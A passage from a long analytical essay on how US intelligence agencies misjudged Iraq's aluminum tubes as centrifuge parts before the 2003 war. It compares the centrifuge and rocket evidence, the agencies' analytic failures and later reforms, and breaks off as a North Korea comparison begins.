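American agencies learned of the plan in early 2001, the New York Times reports, citing the Senate Intelligence Committee's later inquiry. That spring an Australian defense official asked Cordukes for a sample, and he brought one or two back from China. The mill had made only about 2,000 tubes when it shipped them to Jordan in late May. Under American pressure, the Chinese government then asked the mill to stop production, and Jordan seized the shipment after it arrived.

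The Jordanian company had told Cordukes that the tubes would become flanges and pulleys for cars. In the account that National Review quotes, an Iraqi agent said they were for race-car parts in Lebanon. These stories are weak evidence that the tubes were for centrifuges, because UN sanctions barred Iraq from buying them secretly for any purpose, so a rocket maker had nearly as much reason to lie as a centrifuge maker. The buyers also hid this purchase much less carefully than Iraq had hidden its centrifuge purchases before 1991. Cordukes said his company found the request on an aluminum trade website, and he negotiated by ordinary telephone, email and fax.

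Iraq kept trying to buy such tubes until the war, through other traders and with tighter specifications. Altogether it sought more than 100,000.

### A match with a rocket Iraq already made

The Nasser 81 is a small rocket that soldiers fire in salvos from a ground launcher. Its aluminum body is also the motor case, so it has to withstand the pressure of the burning propellant. Iraq began copying it around 1984 from the Medusa, an Italian rocket for aircraft that Iraq found too expensive to keep importing.

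The tubes Iraq ordered in 2000 had the same alloy, diameter, length and wall thickness as those it had used for the Nasser 81 rocket, and inspectors had this on file. Albright reports that Iraq declared 160,000 such tubes after the 1991 war. The Department of Energy's intelligence note *Iraq* (13 September 2002) puts the stock at 66,437 in 1996, when Iraq described the rocket to the UN. By 1998 about 50,000 remained, because Iraq had made some into rockets and others had spoiled. The 2000 order was for 60,000 tubes, well under half the number Iraq had once held for the same purpose.

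The tubes' walls were exactly as thick as those of the Nasser 81 rocket, although the Army's rocket analysts thought them too thick for a rocket body. Russia, Switzerland and twelve other countries have made rockets from the tubes' alloy, 7075-T6, according to the WMD Commission's *Case Study* of Iraq. The United States also uses it in the motor of its Hydra 70 helicopter rocket. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) nevertheless took the alloy as a hint of nuclear use.

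Iraq's testing also pointed toward rockets. According to the Energy Department's note, Iraq had reportedly tested tubes under pressure, which is how engineers usually check a rocket motor. To check a centrifuge rotor, they would spin the tube, balance it and look for flaws in the metal.

A match on every dimension is unlikely to be chance, but Iraq might have arranged it on purpose. A country with a declared rocket program could order rocket-sized tubes, say they were for rockets and then make centrifuge rotors from them. The CIA came to believe something like this, and measuring the tubes could not refute it.

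Disguising centrifuge tubes as rocket parts would have been a poor plan, though. Jaffar, who had led Iraq's enrichment work before 1991, said after the war that rockets would not have been a very useful cover story because Iraq had trouble importing anything. His comments appear in *Nuclear*, a volume of the Iraq Survey Group's final report. The disguise would also have forced Iraq to design its centrifuges around the width of a rocket.

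### How good a centrifuge would they make?

Centrifuge experts at the CIA and the Energy Department agreed that they needed to find out whether the tubes were wide enough for gas to flow properly inside and whether the walls were too thick.

The CIA asked Oak Ridge National Laboratory, an Energy Department laboratory with long experience in enrichment, about the tubes' width. The lab's experts found that a centrifuge with an 81 mm rotor could enrich uranium, but not well. Before 1991, Iraq had built a prototype with German help. It used a carbon-fiber rotor about 145 mm wide and had four to five times the output of an 81 mm machine.

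A centrifuge made from the tubes would have produced less than two grams of highly enriched uranium a year, so Iraq would have needed a very large plant. The WMD Commission reports that making one bomb a year would have taken 10,000 to 14,000 of these machines. Iraq was seeking enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000 machines, which could have produced 170 to 260 kilograms a year, or eight to ten bombs' worth. The Energy Department pointed out that no country seeking a bomb had ever run so many centrifuges.

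The CIA took the size of the order as a sign that Iraq planned tens of thousands of centrifuges. But Iraq had never run a group of linked centrifuges, and the order would have supplied about ten times as many rotors as it needed to make one bomb a year. The quantity was unremarkable for an order of rocket bodies.

A centrifuge plant needs much more than rotors. In the October 2002 estimate, the CIA judged that Iraq would need 25,000 machines to make two bombs a year. Albright calculates that these would also have required 50,000 bearings, 25,000 outer casings and 50,000 end caps, many of them made from materials that Iraq could not legally import. Nobody detected orders on that scale. Agencies did see Iraq seeking magnets, balancing machines and machine tools, but missile factories and ordinary workshops use these as well as centrifuge plants. The missing orders don't prove that there was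 no plant, since American analysts had also missed Iraq's calutrons. But Iraq had not hidden the tube order well, so it is unlikely to have hidden all the others perfectly.

Some specialists also expected the narrow rotor to lose more uranium gas from the top than Iraq's earlier designs did. Albright cites calculations by E. von Halle, a retired Oak Ridge expert, for a comparable machine. If each stage of the plant lost 0.1 percent of its gas, Iraq would need about 1.7 times as many machines to make the same amount of weapons-grade uranium, or roughly 43,000 instead of 25,000. At 0.2 percent it would need more than 65,000. A 0.1 percent loss would add only about 6 percent to the size of a plant making reactor fuel, presumably because weapons-grade uranium has to go through many more stages.

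### Two old designs

A thicker wall makes a rotor heavier without letting it spin much faster, because the extra metal adds about as much load as strength. The CIA argued that the thick tubes were still plausible rotors by comparing them with two old centrifuge designs that used aluminum.

The American physicist Jesse Beams developed a gas centrifuge during the 1940s. A common version had about the same inside diameter as Iraq's tubes, but its walls were nearly twice as thick. In the late 1980s Iraq worked on its own Beams machine, with a rotor about 100 mm wide and walls more than 3 mm thick, but gave up in 1989 without ever putting uranium gas into it. Beams never got the design beyond a pilot plant, so the Energy Department considered any resemblance to it irrelevant.

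The other design is named after Gernot Zippe, who worked on it in the Soviet Union after the Second World War. It did work, and some of its rotors were close to 81 mm wide. But Zippe told Albright that the walls were about a millimeter thick or less. CIA analysts thought an unclassified description of the design could be read as allowing walls of up to 2.8 mm, which is still thinner than the walls of the tubes Iraq ordered. The Energy Department disagreed with that reading, and its own figure for the thickest suitable wall is classified. None of these machines, including Iraq's own, matched the tubes in both width and wall thickness.

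A CIA analyst who had once worked in the American centrifuge program tried to show by calculation that the tubes could serve as centrifuge rotors. At first he assumed that Iraq would only have to cut the tubes to length, and he compared their weight with that of a Zippe rotor. Energy Department experts pointed out that he had left out the end caps and an internal baffle. He added the caps and offset their weight by assuming that Iraq would machine the walls down from 3.3 mm to 1 mm.

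This change made it more plausible that Iraq could use the tubes as rotors but less plausible that it had ordered them for that purpose. Few engineers who wanted a thin tube would order a thick one and cut away more than two-thirds of the metal. A buyer under sanctions might accept whatever was available, but Iraq's buyers had turned down a different size, and 70 mm is one of the published diameters of Zippe's rotors.

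The CIA had a better answer to complaints that aluminum centrifuges performed poorly. Its analysts expected Iraq to build what it could, even if better designs existed, and old aluminum designs were the only ones Iraqi engineers had built without extensive help from foreign experts.

Iraq probably could not have built a centrifuge from the tubes. Mahdi al-Ubaydi, who had run the centrifuge program before 1991, told the Iraq Survey Group that nobody in Iraq could have redesigned a centrifuge around an 81 mm aluminum rotor. His team had needed two and a half years to understand a working design from abroad, and he said he would have hesitated "a million times" before changing its size. Iraq also had 500 tons of 7075 aluminum shafts, 120 mm wide, imported before 1990. The Iraq Survey Group thought that if Iraq had wanted centrifuges, it could have made wider tubes from these shafts without ordering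 anything from abroad.

### The spin tests

The CIA also hired a contractor to test whether the tubes could survive centrifuge speeds. In the first test, the contractor reportedly spun one successfully at 60,000 revolutions a minute. In the October 2002 estimate, analysts described this as only a rough indication that the tubes were suitable and said faster tests would follow. They were right to be cautious, because the stress in a spinning tube rises with the square of its speed and is two and a quarter times as high at 90,000 revolutions a minute as at 60,000.

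The contractor ran the faster tests in January 2003, and its first results suggested that the tubes were too weak. The CIA objected that the contractor had not separated failures of the tubes from failures of the test equipment. The contractor then issued a "correction" with new data, which the CIA took to show that the tubes could spin at 90,000 revolutions a minute. Energy Department experts thought the results did not support that conclusion.

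The CIA's objection may have been sound, since faulty equipment can wreck a good tube. But the result is hard to trust because the contractor reversed it after the client complained. A former senior intelligence official told the WMD Commission that the tests were "like throwing a lighted match into gasoline".

Passing a spin test at 90,000 rpm would have shown only that the metal was strong enough for a centrifuge rotor. Rocket makers choose the same alloy for its strength, so tubes meant for rockets would have passed too.

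### Coating, precision and price

The tubes' anodized coating suited rockets better than centrifuges. The Department of Energy explained that bare aluminum already resists uranium hexafluoride gas, so a centrifuge rotor doesn't need a coating and might work less predictably with one. Missile makers routinely anodize aluminum parts so that they don't scrape and stick as they slide past each other at launch.

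The Iraqis gave investigators a different but compatible reason for the coating. Iraq had bought uncoated tubes from Germany in the 1980s and stored them outdoors, stacked on their sides and touching, and they had corroded. Other tubes of the same alloy stood upright nearby, with nylon mesh between them. A Baghdad engineer compared the two lots and recommended better protection. The head of the Military Industrialization Commission, Abd al-Tawab Huwaysh, had reportedly been upset when he saw the corroded tubes in 1998, so his staff had good reason to be careful. The earlier corrosion also explains why Iraq wanted the new tubes packed so carefully.

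The tolerances, or how far each dimension could differ from its specified figure, were the best evidence that the tubes were for centrifuges. The CIA and the DIA argued that nobody would pay for such precision in a rocket. Even the Energy Department thought the requirements looked excessive for rockets, but it noted that they were looser than those Iraq had used for its own centrifuges. If Iraq had planned to thin the walls, it would also have been cutting away surfaces it had paid to have made precisely.

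This argument may not apply to the first order. Albright says the tubes seized in Jordan were rough inside and the stricter requirements came in later orders, but the account in National Review describes the 2001 tubes as extraordinarily precise. The Iraq Survey Group traces the strict limits to a committee that Huwaysh set up in 2000 to make the rockets more accurate. It says Iraq had used the committee's diameter limits in its purchase attempts since April 2002.

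The table shows how far the diameters could vary, from the smallest permitted size to the largest.

| Tubes | Outside diameter (about 81 mm) | Inside diameter (about 74.4 mm) |
|---|---|---|
| Original Italian rocket | 0.4 mm | 0.5 mm |
| German tubes Iraq bought in the late 1980s | 0.4 mm | 0.4 mm |
| Iraq's requirement for imports after 2000 | 0.1 mm | 0.1 mm |
| Iraq's own tubes, 2003 | 0.3 mm | 0.2 mm |

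The rocket's chief designer told investigators that he had derived the diameter limits from a weight limit. The committee thought that differences in weight were making the rockets scatter, so it allowed the body's weight to vary by only 30 grams either way. The arithmetic supports his account. On a tube this size, a 0.1 mm change in the outside diameter changes the weight by about 30 grams, and the same change in the inside diameter changes it by slightly less. Together, the diameter limits allow a difference of just under 60 grams between the lightest and heaviest tubes, almost exactly what the weight limit permits.

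A return to the rocket's Italian design doesn't explain the strict limits either, because the Italian limits were four to five times as wide. The committee's chairman, Abd al-Baqi Rashid Shiya, said that such a return was one aim, and the WMD Commission repeats this as a possible reason for the limits.

Some of the strict specifications had little to do with engineering. Huwaysh wanted quick results, so the committee tightened them without properly analyzing why the rockets scattered, and some members reportedly wanted only to look effective. The chief production engineer set a limit on uneven wall thickness twice as strict as the rocket needed, partly because he feared being held responsible for the cost of rejected tubes. The Energy Department told the Senate Intelligence Committee that inexperienced engineers who try to copy equipment often ask for more precision than they need.

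The price is much weaker evidence than the precision. In the October 2002 estimate, analysts took the "up to" $17.50 Iraq had paid per tube as a sign that the purchase had high priority. An American manufacturer quoted the Energy Department $19.27 for a tube without the tight tolerances. A Chinese mill might normally charge less than an American one, so $17.50 could still have been a little high. But the head of the Jordanian trading company told Albright that Russian firms had wanted up to $37, and his own contract was for about $15.

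### What inspectors concluded

Some IAEA experts had built and run aluminum centrifuges in the 1970s for Urenco, the European enrichment company, and the agency had records of Iraq's rocket tubes from its inspections in the 1990s. It was already skeptical of the centrifuge theory in 2001. Inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002, and by January their interim finding agreed with Iraq's explanation that the tubes were for rockets. The Washington Post (2003) reported that experts considered the tubes a "perfect fit" for the rockets and unsuitable for enrichment without extensive changes.

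In March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, reported no evidence that Iraq wanted the tubes for anything except rockets, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*. The agency thought the tubes could be used in a centrifuge but were not directly suited to one.

Iraq weakened its own case in a letter to the IAEA on 6 March by falsely claiming that rockets made with the old German tubes already met the stricter limits. The Iraq Survey Group later found an Iraqi quality-control document with much wider limits for those tubes. The claim made the new requirements look more normal than they were, but the match in alloy and size did not depend on it.

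After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group interviewed the former heads of the nuclear weapons and centrifuge programs, the manager responsible for making rotors, and many of the people who worked on the rocket. Nobody admitted that the tubes had any purpose beyond rockets. The group found no sign of a project to design a centrifuge with an 81 mm aluminum rotor, and it concluded that the rocket program best explained the tubes.

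Officials questioned by an occupying army have reason to deny a bomb program, but in 2003 Ubaydi revealed that he had kept centrifuge parts and documents at his home throughout the 1990s. It's hard to see why he would disclose those and still lie about the tubes. The rocket program also left evidence that no witness could have invented after the war, including the thousands of tubes that inspectors saw in the 1990s.

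The Iraq Survey Group did find that a nuclear organization, Iraq's Atomic Energy Commission, had tested the composition of one of the tubes in early 2001. The commission reportedly did this for the state company that made the rockets, which had also asked for other tests that the commission was not equipped to do. That sounds like a factory using a government laboratory, but the account comes from the same letter of 6 March that was wrong about the German tubes, so it deserves some caution.

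### What the rocket account leaves unexplained

Iraq had little military need for the 81 mm rocket. Its 107 mm and 122 mm rockets already covered the same range, and the 81 mm rocket scattered about twice as widely as the 122 mm one. Shiya said many engineers wanted to drop it. Huwaysh said he was bound to produce it because the army had received launchers and the defense minister was asking for rockets for them. An outside analyst could reasonably have doubted that anyone would go to such trouble over a mediocre weapon. Officials' fear of canceling a superior's project is a believable explanation, but that fear is very hard to see from abroad.

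The locally made tubes are a bigger problem for the rocket explanation. In mid-2002, after failing to import tubes, Iraq began making its own on flow-forming machines. The local tubes were less precise, and workers sometimes stacked them for storage without the packing Iraq demanded from foreign suppliers. Rockets made from them passed flight tests in late 2002, and the army approved the looser design in January 2003. Meanwhile, Iraq was still asking a company in Syria for tubes that met the stricter design.

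If the looser tubes were good enough, Iraq did not need the precise ones for rockets. It still had a reason to import tubes of some kind, because the factory could make about 50 a day running continuously, and 60,000 would take more than three years. The Iraq Survey Group thinks that bureaucratic habit and fear of Huwaysh kept the old requirements in place, and that the army's approval probably came too late for anyone to send new drawings to suppliers. This explanation is plausible but rests mostly on what officials said afterward.

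Iraq also considered steel bodies for the rocket. Shiya rejected the idea because it would have required an almost complete redesign, and the steel tubes that the chief production engineer made were too heavy. The engineer's attempt suggests that the special aluminum was less essential than the orders implied. But it also shows that he was trying to build a working rocket, since Iraq could not have used steel rocket bodies to hide a purchase of aluminum rotors.

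Huwaysh claimed that after the seizure in Jordan he had ordered a switch to a metal that export controls did not cover. Shiya denied receiving any such order, and a 2003 fax from a procurement company still specified the controlled alloy. Their disagreement makes Huwaysh a poor witness, but neither man's account involves centrifuges.

A foreign government reported that someone had asked a potential supplier about 84 mm tubes, which would be too wide for rockets fired from an 81 mm launcher. The Iraq Survey Group could not establish that the request came from Iraq or what the tubes were for, which weakens the report as evidence for centrifuges. Even if confirmed, the size would not rule out rockets, because Iraq's own factory formed its tubes to about 82.5 mm and then machined them down. A centrifuge builder who wanted a wider rotor would also have gained little from three extra millimeters,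 since he already had 120 mm shafts of the same alloy.

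## Why did most American agencies read the tubes wrongly?

The Energy Department judged within weeks of the first report that Iraq's tubes were probably for rockets, and it never changed its mind. In October 2002 most other intelligence agencies signed an estimate that reached the opposite conclusion, although American and IAEA files already contained the dimensions of Iraq's rocket.

### From the first report to the estimate

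During the 1990s, American agencies suspected that Iraq wanted to rebuild its nuclear program but found no firm evidence that it had started. As late as December 2000, they thought Iraq had taken no major steps to do so. According to the WMD Commission's *Case Study* of Iraq, that judgment began to change with the discovery of the tube order in March 2001.

On 11 April 2001 the Energy Department reported that Iraq could make the tubes into centrifuge rotors but more likely wanted them for something like rocket casings. On 14 June the CIA claimed that the tubes' dimensions matched the Zippe centrifuge. Levi's *Technical Difficulties* (2004), an article for the Brookings Institution, calls this "transparent nonsense", and the tubes' walls were far too thick. But the CIA still hedged in another paper that month, calling the tubes "more consistent" with centrifuges and adding that it was considering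 other uses.

In August 2001 the Energy Department pointed out that the tubes' dimensions exactly matched those of Iraq's Nasser 81 rocket. The CIA became more certain anyway. By December it was telling senior officials it believed the tubes were "destined for use" in centrifuges, and in talking points for a high-level meeting in August 2002 it took them as a sign of "clear intent" to make material for a bomb. In the meantime, the Army's rocket analysts had backed the CIA, and the agencies had seen signs that Iraq was looking for magnets and machine tools.

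Officials then made the claim publicly. On 8 September 2002 Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, said on CNN that the tubes "really are only suited for nuclear weapons programs", although even the CIA and the DIA accepted that rocket makers could use them. President Bush repeated the centrifuge claim at the United Nations four days later. According to Albright, officials at first spoke as if nobody disagreed, then admitted the dispute after his institute publicized it, and then tried to discredit the dissenters.

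There was still no National Intelligence Estimate on the subject when Senator Richard Durbin asked for one on 9 September. He wanted it within three weeks, though an estimate normally takes several months. The agencies' representatives settled the text in one very long meeting. They included the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, and the agency now called the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which studies satellite images. The main positions were as follows.

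| Agency | Likely purpose of the tubes | Was Iraq rebuilding its nuclear program? |
|---|---|---|
| CIA and DIA, with the NSA and NGA | Centrifuges | Yes, though the CIA and DIA would not have concluded this without the tubes |
| Energy Department | Rockets | Yes, on other evidence |
| State Department's intelligence bureau (INR) | Rockets | Not shown; at most a limited effort |

The dispute continued after the estimate. On 5 February 2003 Colin Powell told the UN Security Council that "other experts, and the Iraqis themselves" thought the tubes were for rockets. The Energy and State Departments had both commented on a draft of his speech, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Evidence on Iraq's Aluminum Tubes Misrepresented*, but Powell did not say that these experts included his own government's centrifuge specialists.

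### The rocket analysts and the rocket

The CIA relied on the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center for its view of rockets, which was reasonable given the center's specialty. In 2001 the center judged that the tubes would make poor rocket bodies. By September 2002 it considered their use as rocket bodies "highly unlikely".

The commission found that the center's two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of the Nasser 81. They also did not know the tolerances of that rocket, of the Italian Medusa it was copied from, or of similar American rockets. They told investigators that they had never received the Energy Department's August 2001 paper and had no access to the IAEA's records. Even if that is true, they could have asked for both. The commission blames the center's analysts' habit of working almost entirely on Soviet weapons.

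Levi reports that the center compared the tubes with two American rockets, the Mark 40 and Mark 66, and presented the differences as evidence that the tubes were not for rockets. But that comparison turned out to be weak. The Mark 66 has "roughly comparable" specifications, according to the commission, which cites a paper the center published in November 2002. The center still thought the tubes were probably for centrifuges, and titled that paper *Specialty Aluminum Tubes Are an Exercise in Deception*.

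A CIA officer suggested getting the exact specifications of the Medusa, to see whether Iraq might want the tubes for rockets. In early September 2002 the agency refused, saying it had already judged the tubes to be for centrifuges. It obtained the specifications more than a year later, after the invasion.

Those specifications might not have ended the argument. The commission says they were only slightly looser than Iraq's, but the Iraq Survey Group's figures show much wider Italian limits on diameter. If the Survey Group is right, the CIA could still have argued that Iraq wanted more precision than a rocket needed, but it would have had to argue this about a tube that plainly belonged to a known rocket. The refusal to ask Italy for the specifications is hard to defend, since asking would have taken almost no effort.

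The CIA was also not open-minded about its own tests. Levi reports that the Senate Intelligence Committee asked the CIA's centrifuge expert why he had not involved the Energy Department in one analysis of the tubes. He answered that the CIA had paid for the testing and was "trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove".

### How a suspicion became a presumption

The commission does not blame analysts for suspecting Iraq. Under Saddam Hussein, Iraq had used chemical weapons, concealed much of its earlier nuclear work until his son-in-law defected in 1995, and made it impossible for UN inspectors to continue in 1998. But the commission thinks this reasonable suspicion "hardened into a presumption", so that analysts wanted proof that Iraq had no weapons programs. The CIA's nuclear analysts said that only specific information from a very well-placed and reliable human source could have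 convinced them that Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear program. Several human sources did say before the war that Iraq had kept no banned weapons, but intelligence officers tended to dismiss such reports as disinformation.

The surprise of 1991 did a lot to create this attitude. In 1990 analysts had treated a lack of evidence as a sign that Iraq had no organized bomb program, but in 2002 they treated it as a sign that Iraq was hiding one. In January 2003 the CIA explained its limited knowledge of Iraq's nuclear work to policymakers by recalling that it had missed important developments before the Gulf War.

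In both 1990 and 2002, analysts should have asked how likely they were to see a program if one existed. Calutrons had been easy to miss in 1990, but by 2002 analysts were looking hard for centrifuges, so their failure to find orders for casings and bearings should have counted as some evidence against a centrifuge program.

The presumption also affected how analysts treated the rocket explanation. The CIA told senior officials that Iraq "has established a cover story" and suggested that the Iraqis were exploiting news reports about the dispute in Washington. The Army's center noted that Iraqi middlemen began to talk about rockets after those reports. But Iraq had declared the rocket to the IAEA in 1996, so it can't have taken the idea from newspapers in 2002.

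CIA analysts countered the 1996 declaration by questioning whether the tubes inspectors had seen were really the high-strength alloy. The Energy Department replied that Iraq had no plausible reason to falsely claim to be using a metal it was banned from having. The IAEA tested the tubes in early February 2003 and found that they were 7075-T6.

Analysts counted Iraq's statement that the tubes were for rockets as evidence of deception, and so as support for the centrifuge theory. The commission describes the result as a hypothesis that "literally could not be disproved". Iraq might well have made the statement whether or not it was true, so analysts could fairly have given it little weight either way.

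Some later books have tried to explain why Iraq behaved so suspiciously if it had nothing to hide. In *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that Iraq's leaders struggled to make their own officials cooperate with inspectors and feared punishment for revealing past deception. Steve Coll writes in *The Achilles Trap* (2024) that Saddam overestimated the CIA and assumed it knew he had no weapons. American analysts had little access to such information at the time, but they could have considered whether Saddam had given up his weapons. In twelve years they wrote no paper examining that possibility. The national intelligence officer for the Near East and South Asia told the commission that it would have been very difficult to publish the idea, even as an exercise in arguing the other side.

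Robert Jervis, a political scientist who studied the failure for the CIA, argues in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010) that better analysis would mainly have made the agencies less certain, without reversing their conclusion. That seems right about Iraq's weapons programs as a whole, since Iraq's past behavior gave grounds for suspicion. It is less convincing about the tubes, because analysts could check whether they fitted a known rocket, and the Energy Department had already found that they did.

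### How many agencies really agreed?

The agencies that backed the centrifuge theory had not all reached it independently, so its support looked broader than it was. The CIA was more confident about centrifuges because the Army's center had judged that the tubes were unlikely to be for rockets. The DIA then included the center's assessment in its own digest in November 2001. In effect, three organizations were relying on the work of a few analysts who did not know the Nasser 81's dimensions.

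The NSA and NGA sided with the CIA and DIA at the meeting on the estimate, but neither specialized in centrifuge engineering. In 2004 an NSA official claimed that his agency had taken no position on the tubes, but people who had attended the meeting remembered that the NSA had supported the CIA and had not objected when its position was recorded.

The dissenters were not independent of each other either, because the State Department accepted the Energy Department's technical judgment. The number of agencies on each side was therefore weak evidence about the tubes. It mattered more that the Energy Department was responsible for American centrifuge work and had the tubes' dimensions right.

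Albright complains that roughly ten agencies had one vote each, so those with no expertise in centrifuges far outnumbered those with some. The Joint Atomic Energy Intelligence Committee, which analyzed technical nuclear questions for the director of central intelligence, was a better forum. In the spring of 2002 and again in the summer, it offered to hold a meeting on the tubes. The committee says the CIA replied in early August that it was not ready to discuss its position. The CIA says it proposed that month that the committee write an assessment. Congress asked for the estimate before the committee had held a meeting or written an assessment, and its members could not work on both the assessment and the estimate at once.

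The hurry was partly avoidable. The chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee had written to the CIA in July asking for an estimate on covert action that would also cover Iraq's weapons. The agency's congressional office did not pass the request on to the officials who would have begun assessing the weapons. The commission doubts that more time would have changed the main judgments. This is plausible because the two sides had already been arguing for well over a year, though a technical meeting would at least have presented the rocket evidence to the Army's analysts.

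Errors also spread as one analyst built on another's work. In August 2001 the DIA gave the walls of the Zippe centrifuge as 2.8 mm thick, far above the inventor's own figure. According to Levi, the wrong figure then appeared in the October 2002 estimate. The commission calls a related habit "layering", in which analysts base a new judgment on an old one without repeating the doubts about the old one. Layering also occurred across subjects. One senior analyst of chemical weapons said he and his colleagues had been coming to believe that Iraq had little of a chemical program, but changed their minds when an informant reported mobile biological weapons plants, a story he had made up.

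Allied governments also seemed to confirm the general picture. The commission warns that when intelligence services share reports without naming their sources, several may repeat the same information and appear to corroborate one another. The allies were more careful about the tubes than most American agencies. The British said they had no definitive intelligence linking the tubes to a nuclear program, and the commission quotes an Australian inquiry that found the views of Australia's own agency "inconsistent and changeable".

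### Why the Energy Department still thought Iraq was rebuilding

The Energy Department had much weaker grounds for accepting that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program than for its conclusions about the tubes. It relied on four kinds of evidence other than the tubes: attempts to buy magnets and balancing machines, signs that Iraq was keeping its nuclear staff together, activity at suspect sites, and reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa.

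Each piece of evidence was thin. Nobody could show that Iraq had obtained the magnets or machines, and the department conceded that nothing showed the magnets were for nuclear work. According to the estimate, many people at a planned magnet factory had worked on centrifuges before 1991, but they had actually worked on calutrons. The uranium reports were based on the forged Niger documents. No other agency had relied much on the reports to show that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program, but the department reasoned that any secret attempt to buy uranium would be an important sign of Iraq's intentions.

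Officials in other agencies found the department's reasoning hard to follow. The national intelligence officer in charge of the nuclear part of the estimate questioned the department about it at the drafting meeting and still did not fully understand it. The department's analyst denied any political pressure, but told the commission that the department "didn't want to come out before the war and say [Iraq] wasn't reconstituting".

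The estimate recorded that all the agencies except the State Department's bureau agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program, but this hid a disagreement about the evidence. The CIA and DIA would not have reached that conclusion without the tubes, so they evidently found the other evidence insufficient. The Energy Department reached it even though it thought the tubes were irrelevant. A reader who trusted the department on the tubes, and the CIA and DIA on everything else, would have had to agree with the State Department that the case was not proved.

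In its *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004), the Senate Intelligence Committee agreed with the State Department that the intelligence did "not add up to a compelling case for reconstitution". OnTheIssues' *The Senate Intelligence Committee unanimous report on Iraq* (2004) reproduces the passage.

### What happened to the doubts

Senior officials heard that the agencies disagreed. The CIA mentioned the dispute in memoranda from late 2001, and in January 2003 it named the agencies on each side. A summary of the estimate, prepared for the president, also stated that the Energy and State Departments thought the tubes were more likely meant for conventional weapons.

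But the documents gave the dissent less weight than it deserved. A CIA paper of August 2002 mentioned that the agency had considered other uses for the tubes but did not describe other agencies' views. The public version of the estimate described the disagreement as one between "most intelligence specialists" and "some", without revealing that the minority included the government's main experts on centrifuges. Officials had drafted the public paper separately from the secret one, and when they tried to make the two agree, they dropped phrases such as "we assess", which made judgments look more like facts.

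The secret estimate was 90 pages long and included many caveats. On page 13, the agencies admitted that they knew less about Iraq's nuclear program than they had before the Gulf War. By then a reader had twice seen the claim that Iraq was rebuilding the program.

The President's Daily Brief, a set of short intelligence articles delivered each morning, had even less room to express doubt. The commission saw only some of the articles on Iraq, but it found headlines that were more alarming than the text beneath them and information attributed to several sources that depended very heavily on one. When an official asked a follow-up question, the answer was often another article, so other readers saw more and more reports on the same subject. An official who read about the tubes week after week could easily have thought that new evidence kept arriving.

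### The dispute over political pressure

The commission found no case in which an analyst changed a judgment because of political pressure. All the analysts it questioned denied doing so, as had those interviewed by the CIA's ombudsman for politicization. The Senate committee reached a similar conclusion, but three of its Democratic members disagreed, according to the Arms Control Association, because officials had made strong public statements before the estimate and had repeatedly asked analysts to review their judgments.

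Critics think the Robb-Silberman commission asked too narrow a question. Ellen Laipson, a vice chair of the National Intelligence Council until 2002, makes this point in the Arms Control Association's *The Robb-Silberman Report, Intelligence, and Nonproliferation*. Analysts are rewarded for working well with policymakers, she notes, and the president's advisers openly disdained views they disliked. An analyst in that position might change a sentence without ever being ordered to. The commission's instructions also did not allow it to investigate how policymakers had used the intelligence.

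Paul Pillar was the national intelligence officer for the Near East and South Asia at the time. In *Intelligence, Policy, and the War in Iraq* (2006), he argued that the administration had used intelligence to justify a decision it had already made, and that analysts had sensed which answers were welcome. Joshua Rovner's *Fixing the Facts* (2011) gives political pressure a larger role in the agencies' growing certainty during 2002. He argues that leaders are most tempted to pressure intelligence agencies when they have publicly committed to a policy and face opposition at home. Jervis gives pressure a smaller role, partly because intelligence services in countries that opposed the war also believed that Iraq had banned weapons.

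Some of the commission's own evidence supports the critics. CIA weapons analysts told it about managers who rewarded judgments that fitted the consensus and discouraged others. In a 2004 survey, though, 17 percent of the analysts in that center reported that some managers made it hard to publish opposing views, compared with 23 percent across the CIA's analytic branch, so the problem was evidently not confined to Iraq. The Energy Department analyst's admission is stronger evidence, because it connects a doubtful judgment directly to the approaching war.

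Political pressure probably didn't cause the mistake about the tubes. The CIA favored the centrifuge explanation by June 2001, before the September 11 attacks and more than a year before the public campaign for war, and by that December it was telling officials that the tubes were "destined" for centrifuges. Pressure better explains why nobody corrected the mistake in 2002. By the time the agencies voted, Rice and the president had already said in public that the tubes were for centrifuges. Analysts denied that pressure swayed them, but their denials can't settle how much it mattered, because people often don't know why they find one argument more persuasive than another.

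### What the agencies changed

The CIA was slow to admit the error. By March 2005 its analysts agreed that the tubes were most likely for rockets, but the agency had still not published a reassessment. Two analysts who pressed for corrections on biological and chemical weapons said managers had made them leave the CIA's weapons center.

Other changes came faster. In September 2004 the CIA's clandestine service began describing its human sources in more detail so that analysts could judge them better. The National Intelligence Council began requiring agencies to check the reliability of their sources before an estimate used them, and appointed an officer to oversee quality. A law passed in December 2004 created a director of national intelligence above all the agencies and required formal ways of testing alternative explanations.

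The commission welcomed groups whose job is to argue against the prevailing view, but thought they would not be enough unless analysts also tested each piece of evidence against rival explanations. Laipson noted that each reform added offices and that nobody proposed closing any. She thought a smaller system would almost certainly work better.

In 2007 the new director issued analytic standards, Intelligence Community Directive 203, which require analysts to describe how good their sources are, separate evidence from assumptions, express uncertainty properly and consider alternatives. An estimate on Iran that November explained its terms for probability and confidence. It also reversed an earlier judgment, concluding that Iran had stopped its weapons work in 2003, which broadly fits what the IAEA later reported. This is encouraging, but a single estimate is weak evidence that the new standards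 were responsible.

Most of these changes deal with unreliable informants and overconfident language, so they would have done more to prevent the mistake about biological weapons than the one about the tubes. The agencies had actual tubes to examine, and their main failure was not looking up a rocket's specifications.

Analysis of competing hypotheses is a method for considering alternatives in which analysts list the possible explanations and compare each piece of evidence with all of them. Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel (2019) gave 50 intelligence analysts a test problem and had some of them use the method. Those analysts did not follow all its steps. The evidence that the method reduced their tendency to favor one explanation was mixed, and it may have made their judgments less consistent.

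## When were aluminum tubes rightly read as centrifuge parts?

In the autumn of 2002, American agencies also concluded, partly from orders for aluminum tubes, that North Korea was building a plant to enrich uranium for bombs. The evidence that these tubes were for centrifuges is far stronger than the evidence about Iraq's. But the agencies could learn little from the orders about North Korea's progress, and both they and their critics seem to have misjudged that progress.

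### The cargo of the Ville de Virgo

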